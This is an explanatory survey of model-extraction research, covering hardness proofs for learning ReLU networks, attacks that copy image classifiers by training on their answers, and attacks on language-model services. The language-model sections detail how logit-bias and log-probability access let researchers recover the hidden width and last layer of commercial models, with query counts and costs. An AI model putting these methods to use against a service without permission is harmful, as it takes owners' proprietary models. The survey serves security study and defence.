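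Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) independently proved a stronger correlational bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*. The exponent in their bound grows with the number of units rather than with the logarithm of that number. Their hard function depends on only two directions, and its positive and negative units cancel so that no low-degree polynomial is correlated with it. The learner has to find the plane containing these directions.

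When a network's output weights are all positive, its units can't cancel in this way. The average of f(x)·(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, then reveals the hidden directions, and a learner can estimate this average with correlational queries. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this to learn such networks with at most about √(log n) units in polynomial time. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) removes that limit.

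For yes-or-no labels, Goel and colleagues proved a bound that covers all statistical queries. The network's output, mapped to a value between −1 and 1, determines the probability that the label is +1, and the learner sees only the label drawn. An attacker who receives the victim's score sees the probability, so the bound does not apply.

*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) also covers all statistical queries, with single units as targets. But its bound is for agnostic learning, where labels can deviate from the unit's output, so it does not apply to a victim's noise-free answers.

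| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Labels | Queries | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1 | Log-concave, such as Gaussian or uniform | Exact numbers | Gradual, limited accuracy | 2^Ω(n) queries |
| Goel and colleagues, regression | 1, with m units | Gaussian | Exact numbers | Correlational | n^Ω(log m) queries, or a tolerance below n^−Ω(log m) |
| Goel and colleagues, classification | 1, with m units | Gaussian | Random ±1 | Any | The same |
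| Diakonikolas and colleagues | 1, with k units | Gaussian | Exact, or with random noise of mean zero | Correlational | A tolerance of n^−Ω(k), or exponentially many queries |
| *Functional Gradients* | A single ReLU unit | Gaussian | Arbitrary noise | Any | Exponential resources |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | Exact numbers | Any | More than polynomially many queries, or a tolerance below any inverse polynomial |

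### Why exact numbers seemed to rule out a general bound

Suppose the label y is the product of an unknown set of Gaussian inputs. Different products are uncorrelated, so correlational queries run into the same difficulty as with parities. But the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln|y| = Σ ln|x_i|,

where i runs over the unknown set. The covariance of ln|y| and ln|x_i| is π²/8, or about 1.23, if input i belongs to the set, and 0 otherwise. About n queries therefore identify the whole set, apart from some clipping to keep the query functions bounded. If the inputs are ±1 instead, the product is a parity, every logarithm is 0 and the method fails.

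Goel and colleagues cite similar algorithms for Hermite polynomials. They conclude that a large family of uncorrelated functions is never enough by itself to rule out efficient SQ algorithms for real-valued targets. This weakness in the argument also helps gradient descent on reused batches, which transforms the label too.

In *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes found a more general obstacle. Their SQ algorithm needs few queries for any family in which two different functions almost never give the same answer. For example, if the victim is one of a million known functions of this kind, a single input and its exact answer identify it. Each function can be given a 20-digit binary number. Query function i looks up the only function that gives the answer y on the input x, and returns digit i of that function's number. The query's average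 is exactly 0 or 1, so 20 queries with a tolerance of 0.4 are enough.

This attack is impractical because each lookup may require a search through the whole family. But SQ lower bounds count queries and ignore computing time, so no such bound can hold for these families. The method also depends on exact answers. Song and colleagues require queries to change gradually as y changes, which excludes this method because a tiny change in y leads to a completely different function. A ±1 label contains at most one bit, and two uncorrelated ±1 functions agree on half of all inputs.

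According to Chen and colleagues, most researchers had come to believe that a full SQ bound for real-valued functions required noise in the labels.

### Hiding a parity in a ReLU network

Chen and colleagues got around this obstacle with networks whose answers reveal at most one bit about the target. They built on a 2021 technique by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi that turns a function f of bits into a ReLU network with Gaussian inputs.

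The sign of each input stands for a bit. A ReLU network can't compute signs exactly because its output never jumps, so it uses a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between −δ and δ. Inputs on the ramp would make the network evaluate f at fractions instead of bits, which could reveal its weights. To prevent this, each input also has an alarm, a function that is 1 between −δ and δ, falls to 0 at ±2δ and stays there. The network computes

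F(z) = ReLU(f(ramps) − sum of the alarms).

Take δ = 0.001, and let f be 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise:

| Input z | Alarms | F(z) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −1.3) | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| (0.0015, −1.3) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.0005, −1.3) | 1 and 0 | 0 |

With 60 inputs, all the alarms are at 0 for about 91% of Gaussian inputs.

The output depends on f only through its value on one bit string, so anyone with labelled bit strings can produce labelled Gaussian inputs. They draw a random size for each coordinate, give it the sign its bit indicates and compute the new label from the formula. Statistical queries translate similarly, by averaging each query function over the random sizes. An SQ algorithm that copies these networks would therefore learn parities, which takes on the order of 2ⁿτ² queries. The algorithm of Vempala and Wilmes doesn't help, because any two of these networks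 have identical outputs on a large share of inputs.

The ramps, the parity and the outer ReLU take one layer each, which makes three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues removed the outer ReLU. A parity depends only on how many of its bits are 1, so they add up one small network for each possible count. Each of these must output 0 if the count is different or an alarm is at 1. For two alarms s₁ and s₂ and a suitable function ψ, they use the combination

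ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1),

which is 0 whenever s₁ or s₂ is 1. The same formula for n alarms would have 2ⁿ terms. A shortened version copes with up to m alarms at 1 and needs at most about n^(2m) units. The proof lets m grow slowly with n, then adds unused inputs so that the size of the network is polynomial in the number of inputs. This padding weakens the bound from exponential to superpolynomial.

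Removing the outer ReLU weakens what the theorem implies about extraction. The shortened formula gives 0 whenever all the alarms are at 0, and the proof makes alarms extremely rare, with a probability of about n^(−10m) per input. Even for n = 60 and m = 1, fewer than one Gaussian input in 10¹⁵ produces a nonzero output. A copy that always answers 0 therefore has almost perfect fidelity, and the theorem concerns only copies with a polynomially small error. The version with three hidden layers is more relevant to an attacker who would accept a rough copy, because efficient SQ algorithms cannot achieve even a squared error of 1/64 there.

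### Rounding in place of noise

Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can break parity networks by keeping the inputs whose answers reveal the parity's value, converting them to bits and using Gaussian elimination. They therefore gave a second proof based on learning with rounding (LWR). An LWR function has a secret vector w of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. It computes ⟨w, x⟩ modulo q and rounds the result to one of p levels.

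For q = 16, p = 4, w = (3, 5) and x = (2, 7), the inner product is 41, which is 9 modulo 16. Dividing by 4 gives 2.25, which rounds to level 2. The attacker learns only that the value before rounding was 6, 7, 8 or 9.

Gaussian elimination can learn parities from noise-free answers, but rounding disrupts it much as noise does. Because the rounding is part of the function, the victim can still give the same answer to a given input every time. Any SQ algorithm needs on the order of qⁿ⁻¹τ² queries to learn these functions. For q = 16, n = 60 and a tolerance of τ = 0.001, that is about 10⁶⁵ queries if the constant factor is 1.

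That bound needs no unproven assumption. If LWR is also hard for algorithms in general, no polynomial-time method can learn networks with two hidden layers from random Gaussian examples, again to a polynomially small error. Assuming that LWR is hard is stronger than the usual assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. Known proofs derive the hardness of LWR from LWE only when the number of examples is limited relative to q, while Chen and colleagues need LWR to be hard for any polynomial number of examples.

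### Attackers who choose their inputs

An attacker who can choose inputs can easily copy an LWR function. The attacker sends inputs with a single non-zero coordinate, so each answer depends on only one entry of w. In the example with q = 16 and p = 4, trying all 15 non-zero values for each of the 60 coordinates takes 900 inputs, which is enough to recover w.

Hardness against such attackers requires pseudorandom functions. These have a secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random functions, even if it chooses the inputs. Knowing a function's outputs on some inputs therefore doesn't help an efficient algorithm predict its output on a new one.

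Chen and colleagues use a pseudorandom function as f in the version with the outer ReLU. Someone who can query only f can compute the network's output at any point z from the signs and sizes of z's coordinates, so real-valued inputs give an attacker no advantage over bits. The kinks from the ramps and alarms are the same for every key, and the alarms hide the kinks inside f.

If the cryptographic assumption holds, some victim networks therefore resist every efficient attack, including direct recovery and training on chosen inputs. Such attacks cannot produce even a rough copy, because the theorem rules out achieving a small constant error on Gaussian inputs. Six hidden layers are enough for this result under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns a long-established method of exchanging secret keys. Under LWE, a larger but fixed number may be needed.

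By contrast, a polynomial-time algorithm can copy any network with one hidden layer from chosen inputs. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this is also possible for networks of intermediate depth. That question seems closely related to an old one about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

### The assumptions after the cryptographic results of late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic shared new results on lattice problems, which include LWE and LWR. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the most prominent result as a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems in quasi-polynomial time, about n^O(log n). The algorithm works on structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these lattices have special algebraic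 properties that make cryptography more efficient.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices and no better classical attacks on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem. The LWR functions of Chen and colleagues use an unstructured random vector. The reported attack therefore gives no reason to abandon their assumption, although the group did not assess LWR itself. Even a quasi-polynomial attack on LWR would not necessarily undermine the theorem, because one version requires only that LWR take slightly more than polynomial time to solve.

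The Diffie–Hellman assumption is less certain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms, so the weaknesses may or may not affect Diffie–Hellman. If they do, the six-layer result would lose its basis, but the result based on LWE would not.

### Would ordinary weights be easier?

All these networks are built to be hard to learn. Somebody would have to set their weights by hand rather than by training, because no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from labelled examples. The theorems therefore show that no efficient attack can work on every ReLU network of a certain depth, but they don't show that any trained model is safe.

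The hardness might also depend on finely tuned weights that a small disturbance would spoil. Smoothed analysis tests this by letting an adversary choose a network and then adding a little random noise to every weight and bias. For one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the noise does remove the hardness, since a 2021 algorithm by Pranjal Awasthi and co-authors learns the disturbed networks in polynomial time.

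Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, proved that networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output remain hard to learn from random Gaussian examples even after random noise is added to their parameters. The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, although each new bit depends on only a fixed number of the original bits.

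Hard networks are therefore not isolated cases, but they may still be rare. The noise can be very small compared with the weights, so a disturbed network stays close to the one the adversary chose. When all the weights are random and the depth is constant, a polynomial-time algorithm by the same three researchers learns most networks to any constant error. Their hardness proof covers only learners that receive random examples, so it does not rule out copying the disturbed networks by querying them on chosen inputs.

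## Image classifiers: what copying by training achieves in practice

Real image classifiers get their weights from training on photographs, unlike the networks in these hardness proofs. Researchers have copied many of these classifiers by training new models on their outputs. Jagielski and colleagues ran such attacks in the 2019 paper where they infer from the theorem on random networks that the attacks are inefficient.

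### Labelling ImageNet with a stronger model

The largest victim model had 193 million parameters and was trained on a billion Instagram images. It ranked the correct class among its top five for 97.2% of test images from ImageNet, a public collection with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. This measure is called top-5 accuracy.

The attacker had the victim score 10% or 100% of ImageNet's training photographs, then trained a new network on those scores without using ImageNet's own labels. For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues trained the same network on the labels. The table gives the results for the larger of their two architectures.

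| Photographs | Source of the labels | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (10%) | ImageNet | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 130,000 (10%) | Victim | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 1.3 million (100%) | ImageNet | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 1.3 million (100%) | Victim | 94.26% | 96.24% |

The victim's answers raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with 10% of the photographs and by 0.6 points with all of them. The 0.6-point gain closed only about a sixth of the gap to the victim, so the attacker gained little from the billion images. As a baseline for the fidelity column, a network that had never seen the victim's answers still reached 95.11%, because it had learned the same task as the victim.

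### Unlabelled images in place of queries

An attacker who has more images than queries can use semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled inputs together. In one version, the network also learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), which requires no answers from the victim. With 10% of ImageNet labelled, this raised the larger copy's top-5 accuracy by another 1.4 points, about as much as the victim's answers had, but made almost no difference to the smaller copy.

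A stronger method, MixMatch, guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on those guesses, using altered versions of the images. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The attacker had all the victim's training images but none of their labels. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Dataset (victim's accuracy) | Training method | 250 queries | 4,000 queries |
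|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (97.36%) | Plain | 79.25%, 79.48% | 94.25%, 94.71% |
| SVHN (97.36%) | MixMatch | 95.82%, 96.38% | 97.07%, 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 (95.75%) | Plain | 53.35%, 53.61% | 86.51%, 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 (95.75%) | MixMatch | 87.98%, 88.79% | 93.29%, 93.99% |

On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries beat plain training with 4,000. An average over 250 answers has a sampling error of about 0.06, so the victim model supplied only coarse information. The rest of the information came from the images and the training method's assumptions about them.

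The bounds for random networks don't rule this out. An attacker can compute averages that don't involve the label without querying the victim. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, these averages contain no information about the victim's weights. Photographs are different, because images of the same class tend to resemble each other and a slight crop rarely changes the class. Deep random sign networks separate even very similar inputs, so if the victim were one, guessing labels from similar images would fill the training set with errors. MixMatch therefore relies on an assumption that distinguishes the victim from a random network. Jagielski and colleagues had named this as one of two ways around such bounds.

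### How much the attacker's own data contributes

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that access to suitable images matters more than how the attacker chooses queries. Their CIFAR-10 victim was 95.54% accurate. Plain training on its answers to a random 10% of its own training images produced a copy that was 79.21% accurate; using 50% raised this to 92.09%. Training on the dataset's true labels worked almost as well and took about as many passes over the data, so the victim was useful mainly as a source of labels.

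This is compatible with the gains on ImageNet. That victim had learned from a billion other images, so its answers contained information that ImageNet's labels lacked. The answers of a victim trained on the same images as the copy add much less information.

Attackers who lack enough suitable images can query the victim with unrelated ones, and the form of its answers then matters more. With 1% of the training images plus images of random noise, a copy trained on the victim's labels reached 26.43% accuracy, while one trained on its full scores reached 47.24%. With 10% of the training images, the figures were 81.31% and 82.56%. Shafran and colleagues also modified the victim to give plausible but wrong answers whenever its confidence was low. Unrelated queries then helped much less, and some copies did worse than they would have without them.

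Extraction may not save money compared with buying labels. Commercial labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400. One data-free attack, which generates its own inputs, needs 20 million queries, so it is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per query before extraction cost more than the labels. Extraction is more likely to save money where labels are expensive, as with medical images. This comparison applies only to attackers who want accuracy. An attacker who wants fidelity, which includes reproducing the victim's mistakes, still has to query the victim.

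Data-free attacks have since become possible with far fewer queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) generated images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and trained copies that started from weights learned on ImageNet. They used active learning, which selects the inputs that seem most useful for training. With 10,000 queries that returned only labels, the copies agreed with three CIFAR-10 victims on 76% to 79% of test images. Earlier data-free attacks typically took millions of queries, although the best of them produced more accurate copies. The new attack is not strictly data-free, because the image generator and the starting weights both came from training on large collections of real photographs.

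An attacker who checks the copy on generated images can also overestimate how closely it matches the victim. One copy agreed with its victim on 97.5% of the generated images that the attacker had set aside for checking, but on only 74% of real test images.

Choosing queries carefully also helps with real images. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) selects public images or texts on which the current copy is uncertain, then narrows them to a varied set on which the copy and the victim probably disagree. With about 1,000 to 8,500 label-only queries, its copies reached roughly 60% to 95% of the victim's accuracy.

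*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, usually no more than one for each of the victim's training images. Data-free attacks that used millions of queries made at least 100 per training image. CIFAR-10 appeared in 38 of the 47 papers. Few attacked classifiers for large, complex datasets, where the numbers could be very different.

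### Randomness in training

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely training can match a victim model under conditions that favoured the attacker. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and trained the copies on data that the victim had labelled. Some copies also had the same starting weights as the victim and received the examples in the same order.

| Inputs for the comparison | Agreement, same starting weights and order | Agreement, both different |
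|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Test images altered to fool the victim | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random images | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the middle column to the graphics processor, whose rounding errors can differ from run to run. These tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Different training labels may also have contributed, since the copies learned from the victim's answers, while the victim presumably learned from the dataset's original labels.

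This ceiling is separate from the SQ bound, which applies to both deterministic and randomized learners. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn, the disagreement between two trained models, cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because two models that are both right must agree. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy therefore agree on at least 80% of test images, even if neither is a copy of the other. Churn can be far below this limit, since repeated runs of a deterministic algorithm on the same data produce identical models, however inaccurate. Making an algorithm deterministic thus eliminates churn but does not help it learn an SQ-hard function.

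The ceiling also depends on the training method. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) found that independent runs agreed more often when the final model used a running average of the weights from many training steps. Even for Fashion-MNIST, 93.7% is not a firm limit. In a preliminary experiment, Jagielski and colleagues raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by also training the copy to match the victim's gradients, which requires a victim that reveals them.

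### Copying the victim's mistakes

Copies reproduce a victim's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues measured this on their three CIFAR-10 victims, training each copy on labels for 45,000 of the original training images and using the same architecture as the victim.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity | Correct answers copied | Mistakes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
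| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

One victim, a ResNet-34, was trained from scratch, but its copy started from ImageNet weights. The copy therefore classified 96.67% of test images correctly, 3 percentage points more than the victim. The higher accuracy suits a thief who wants an accurate model, but it lowers the copy's fidelity to the victim.

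A copy's fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, reached 98.99% fidelity on a CIFAR-10 victim with 90.13% accuracy. The victim was wrong on 9.87% of test images and the copy disagreed with it on 1.01%, so the copy must have reproduced at least 89% of the victim's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits a copy's fidelity, which describes their own attacks well but does not hold in general.

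Their method, MEBooster, adds three steps to an existing attack. The attacker begins by estimating the directions of the victim's first-layer weights from averages. Let F(x) be the victim's vector of scores, p(x) the density of the inputs and S(x) the gradient of ln p(x). Under mild conditions,

E[F(x)·S(x)ᵀ] = −E[∇F(x)].

The input affects the scores only through the first layer, so each row of this matrix is a combination of first-layer weight vectors. The attacker runs another algorithm to try to separate these vectors. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers, S(x) is −x, so the attacker needs only the average product of each score and each input coordinate. These averages are answers to correlational queries over a distribution that the attacker chooses, so this step fits the extended SQ model.

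The attacker also makes every layer of the copy five times as wide as the victim's and, after the usual attack, trains the copy further on all the collected answers. Widening contributed most of the gain on CIFAR-10, where it alone raised the fidelity of one data-free attack from 91.35% to 97.92%. Using only the estimated starting weights raised it to 91.72%.

The query budget for CIFAR-10 was 50 million, or 1,000 for each training image. On Fashion-MNIST, MEBooster reached 96.50% fidelity with a budget of 10 million. When it used real images from a public dataset instead of generated ones, its fidelity on CIFAR-10 was only 87.86%. An ordinary attack reached only 94.25% fidelity even when Xiao and colleagues gave it the victim's architecture, starting weights, training data and optimiser settings.

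### Are trained victims hard in the SQ sense?

Nobody appears to have measured how close trained victim models come to SQ-hard functions. One difficulty is that SQ hardness is a property of a class of functions, not of a single function, so a measurement would need a class, such as all the classifiers an owner might have obtained for the same task with different random seeds and data.

The experiments on churn give a partial answer. Independently trained classifiers for an easy task agree on most test images, whereas a class with a high SQ dimension contains many nearly uncorrelated functions. Das and colleagues proved that a deep random network has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance. A good classifier is strongly correlated with the true labels, and so with every other good classifier.

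A classifier's mistakes may still be hard to copy, even when the SQ dimension is low. A more useful measurement would be how well an SQ algorithm can predict one classifier's answers on inputs where many similar classifiers disagree. The MEBooster result suggests that the mistakes of at least one small victim model are learnable, although the attack could choose its inputs and used stochastic gradient descent, which is not always an SQ algorithm.

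Daniely and Vardi proved that most networks are hard to learn when their weights are drawn from any of several natural distributions, and their results include small convolutional networks with random filters. Training does not draw weights from any of these distributions, so the proof does not cover trained classifiers. Many owners also start from a public model and fine-tune it on their own images. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) considers this situation. An attacker may then be able to start from the same weights, an advantage that theorems about unknown random weights do not take into account.

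Owners can train a victim model to be harder to copy. Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favours large weights. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the fidelity of one MEBooster attack from 94.32% to 29.51% and lowered the victim's accuracy by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the same attack still reached 88.05% fidelity, and an ordinary attack with real images lost almost no fidelity. Under the theory behind this defence, the difficulty of copying grows only polynomially with the size of the weights, so even the large drop on Fashion-MNIST is not evidence of the exponential hardness in the SQ bounds.

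## Language models: richer answers and cheaper copies

An ImageNet classifier returns at most 1,000 scores per photograph, while a language model may compute 100,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Each score, called a logit, reflects how likely one token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. Commercial services release only part of this output, usually the generated text and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Researchers have still computed the last layer of commercial models from such answers, and companies train rival models on the text.

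### The last layer of a toy model

Most language models end with a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a vector g of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. A matrix W with one row per token then turns g into the logits, Wg. The hidden width is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the Llama models, for example, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

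Consider a model with three tokens and a hidden width of 2, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| Prompt | Hidden vector g | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The attacker sees only the logits. The logits for prompt C equal those for B minus those for A, so all three vectors lie in one plane, and no other prompt can produce logits outside it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds linear dependences like this in any matrix. It splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the data extend in that direction. Here the singular values are 6.36, 2.36 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the hidden width is 2.

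The decomposition also gives the plane itself, which determines W up to an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. The attacker can't distinguish W from WG, because a model whose earlier layers produced G⁻¹g instead of g would return the same logits.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models. Rounding makes the extra singular values tiny instead of zero, so they looked for the sharpest drop between consecutive values. The estimated width was within 1 of the true width for five models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that this model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

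### Reading logits through a commercial service

OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens rather than their logits, and it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A log-probability equals the logit minus a number that depends on all the logits. This number is the same for every token in one answer, so the attacker can cancel it by subtracting one token's log-probability from another's.

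Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and another token has a logit of −2, too low to appear in the top five. Adding a bias of 10 to the second token raises its logit to 8. The two log-probabilities now differ by 3, and correcting for the bias gives the true difference of 7. With five log-probabilities per answer, each query reveals four logits relative to the most likely token. Recovering all 100,000 logits takes 25,000 queries, but an attacker who wants only the hidden width, h, can use a subset of slightly more than h tokens.

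With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

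OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It also asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. The guess may be right, but OpenAI did not use a power of two for babbage-002.

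Finlayson and colleagues found other uses for the space that contains a model's logits. It identifies the model, because even successive training checkpoints of one small model occupied different spaces. Customers could use this to check which model a service is running. Knowing the space also reduces the number of queries needed for later outputs. For a model of width 4,096, about 800 queries determine all 100,000 logits for a new prompt.

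After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. Even if a service hides log-probabilities, an attacker who can set biases can still recover the logits. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's logit. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit and recovered about 18 bits. Removing the bias option would stop both attacks, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers.

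The last layer is a small part of a language model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They did find a way to learn slightly more about the last layer. A normalisation step puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid restricts G to rotations and reflections, which roughly halves the number of unknown values. The computing time can grow with h⁶, and they demonstrated the method only on a model with 14 million parameters. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) works out when such a recovery is well posed.

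*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. An attacker can exactly recover a single layer's d × d attention matrix of rank r with d + Crd queries, where C is a constant. If d = 4,096, r = 64 and C = 1, that is about 270,000 queries for a matrix with 16.8 million entries. The method uses Gaussian vectors as inputs, but commercial language models accept only tokens.

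### Recovering the last layer with statistical queries

The SVD of the logits is closely related to PCA by queries. If the attacker collects n logit vectors, the squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues of a matrix in which each entry is the average product of two logits. Each entry is a statistical query, but not a correlational one, because it multiplies two parts of the model's answer.

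The computation therefore has SQ form, but it would need a small tolerance. If the logits are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker uses m tokens, with m much larger than h, the eigenvalues add up to at most m, so the smallest of the h non-zero ones is at most m/h. As in PCA, the oracle's errors can add up, here to a false eigenvalue of about mτ. To keep it below all the true ones, the attacker needs a τ below 1/h. For h = 2,048, that is about 0.0005, which takes roughly 4 million answers for each average. This is the most favourable case, in which the true eigenvalues are all equal. If they differ, the smallest is below m/h and the tolerance has to be smaller still.

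The real attack on a model of this width took slightly more than 2,048 answers. It needs so few because sampling error does no harm. An average over 2,100 prompts may be far from the true average, but the logit vectors all lie in the same h-dimensional space, and so does any linear combination of them, whereas a statistical query oracle's errors can point outside that space.

The attack therefore resembles Gaussian elimination on parities, which also uses exact linear relations between individual answers, but it is much less fragile. When Carlini and colleagues stored a Llama model's weights in only 8 or 4 bits each, they recovered the same width with the same number of queries. Rounding the entries of W doesn't hide the width, because the rounded matrix still has only h columns.

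### Learning a whole model from chosen prompts

The hidden width limits only the logits for the next token. A similar limit on longer continuations could make an entire model learnable. This limit can be described using a table with a row for every possible prompt of a given length and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that prompt. If the table has rank S, then all its rows are linear combinations of some S of them.

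Liu and Moitra (2024) proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an attacker can efficiently copy any model with this property. In each query, the attacker submits a prompt and receives one random continuation, without any scores. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the vocabulary size, the text length, S and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy assigns every set of texts a probability within η of the victim's.

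The result covers hidden Markov models, an early type of language model in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes at random. A model with S states has rank at most S. These models can produce parities with noise, so learning them from random samples alone is probably infeasible. An attacker who can choose the prompts avoids this difficulty by sampling many continuations of a prompt to estimate the probabilities that follow it. This is much like making an extended statistical query about that prompt.

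Modern language models have more structure in their logits than in their probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes this structure using a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the continuation. The rank of this table is the model's logit rank.

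A very low logit rank does not make a model learnable from samples. Golowich and colleagues show that a model of rank 2 can produce parities with noise. The prompt can be a string of random bits, and the hidden state stores a sign that flips whenever a 1 appears in one of the secret positions. The sign then makes one final token slightly likelier than another. Noise hides this difference in sampled text, but an attacker who sees the logits can read the sign directly, then find the secret positions by flipping one prompt bit at a time and checking whether the sign changes.

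In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same researchers proved that logit queries also work when the rank is only approximately low. Their algorithm has four main steps:

1. For each position in the text, find a set of prompts whose rows can represent the rows of typical prompts.
2. Query the logits after each of these prompts, followed by each continuation in a small test set.
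3. Sample new texts from the victim and check whether combinations of the known rows predict their logits.
4. If a prediction fails, add the continuation that exposed the failure to the test set, and start again.

Each failure reveals a direction that the test set did not cover. If the logit rank is d, there can be only about d failures per position, up to logarithmic factors.

The copy writes text by updating the coefficients of its combination after every token. A simple update could multiply their size by d each time, or by 10²⁰ over 20 tokens when d = 10. The algorithm avoids this growth by solving for all the coefficients together, with none larger than 2. It also tolerates small errors in the logits, so its advantage over learning from samples comes from the choice of prompts and the form of the answers, not from perfect precision.

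Golowich and colleagues demonstrated a simplified version on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and wrote lines such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

### Do real models have low logit rank?

Golowich and colleagues measured parts of the logit table for five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Mamba and Gemma families. They used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and usually only the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation.

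The singular values fell roughly as a power of their position, i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ in most cases (0.536 for OLMo-7B). When α is above ½, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the table grows. When α is below ½, high accuracy requires a rank that grows in proportion to the table. An untrained OLMo model had an α of 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not just from the architecture.

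They also found that the relations between prompts carry over to other continuations. They wrote a target prompt as a combination of nonsense prompts made of shuffled tokens, then combined the model's logits for those prompts to continue the target. The resulting text clearly reflected the target prompt, and its token probabilities were closer to the real model's than those of an earlier training checkpoint. However, finding the combination required some queries that contained the target.

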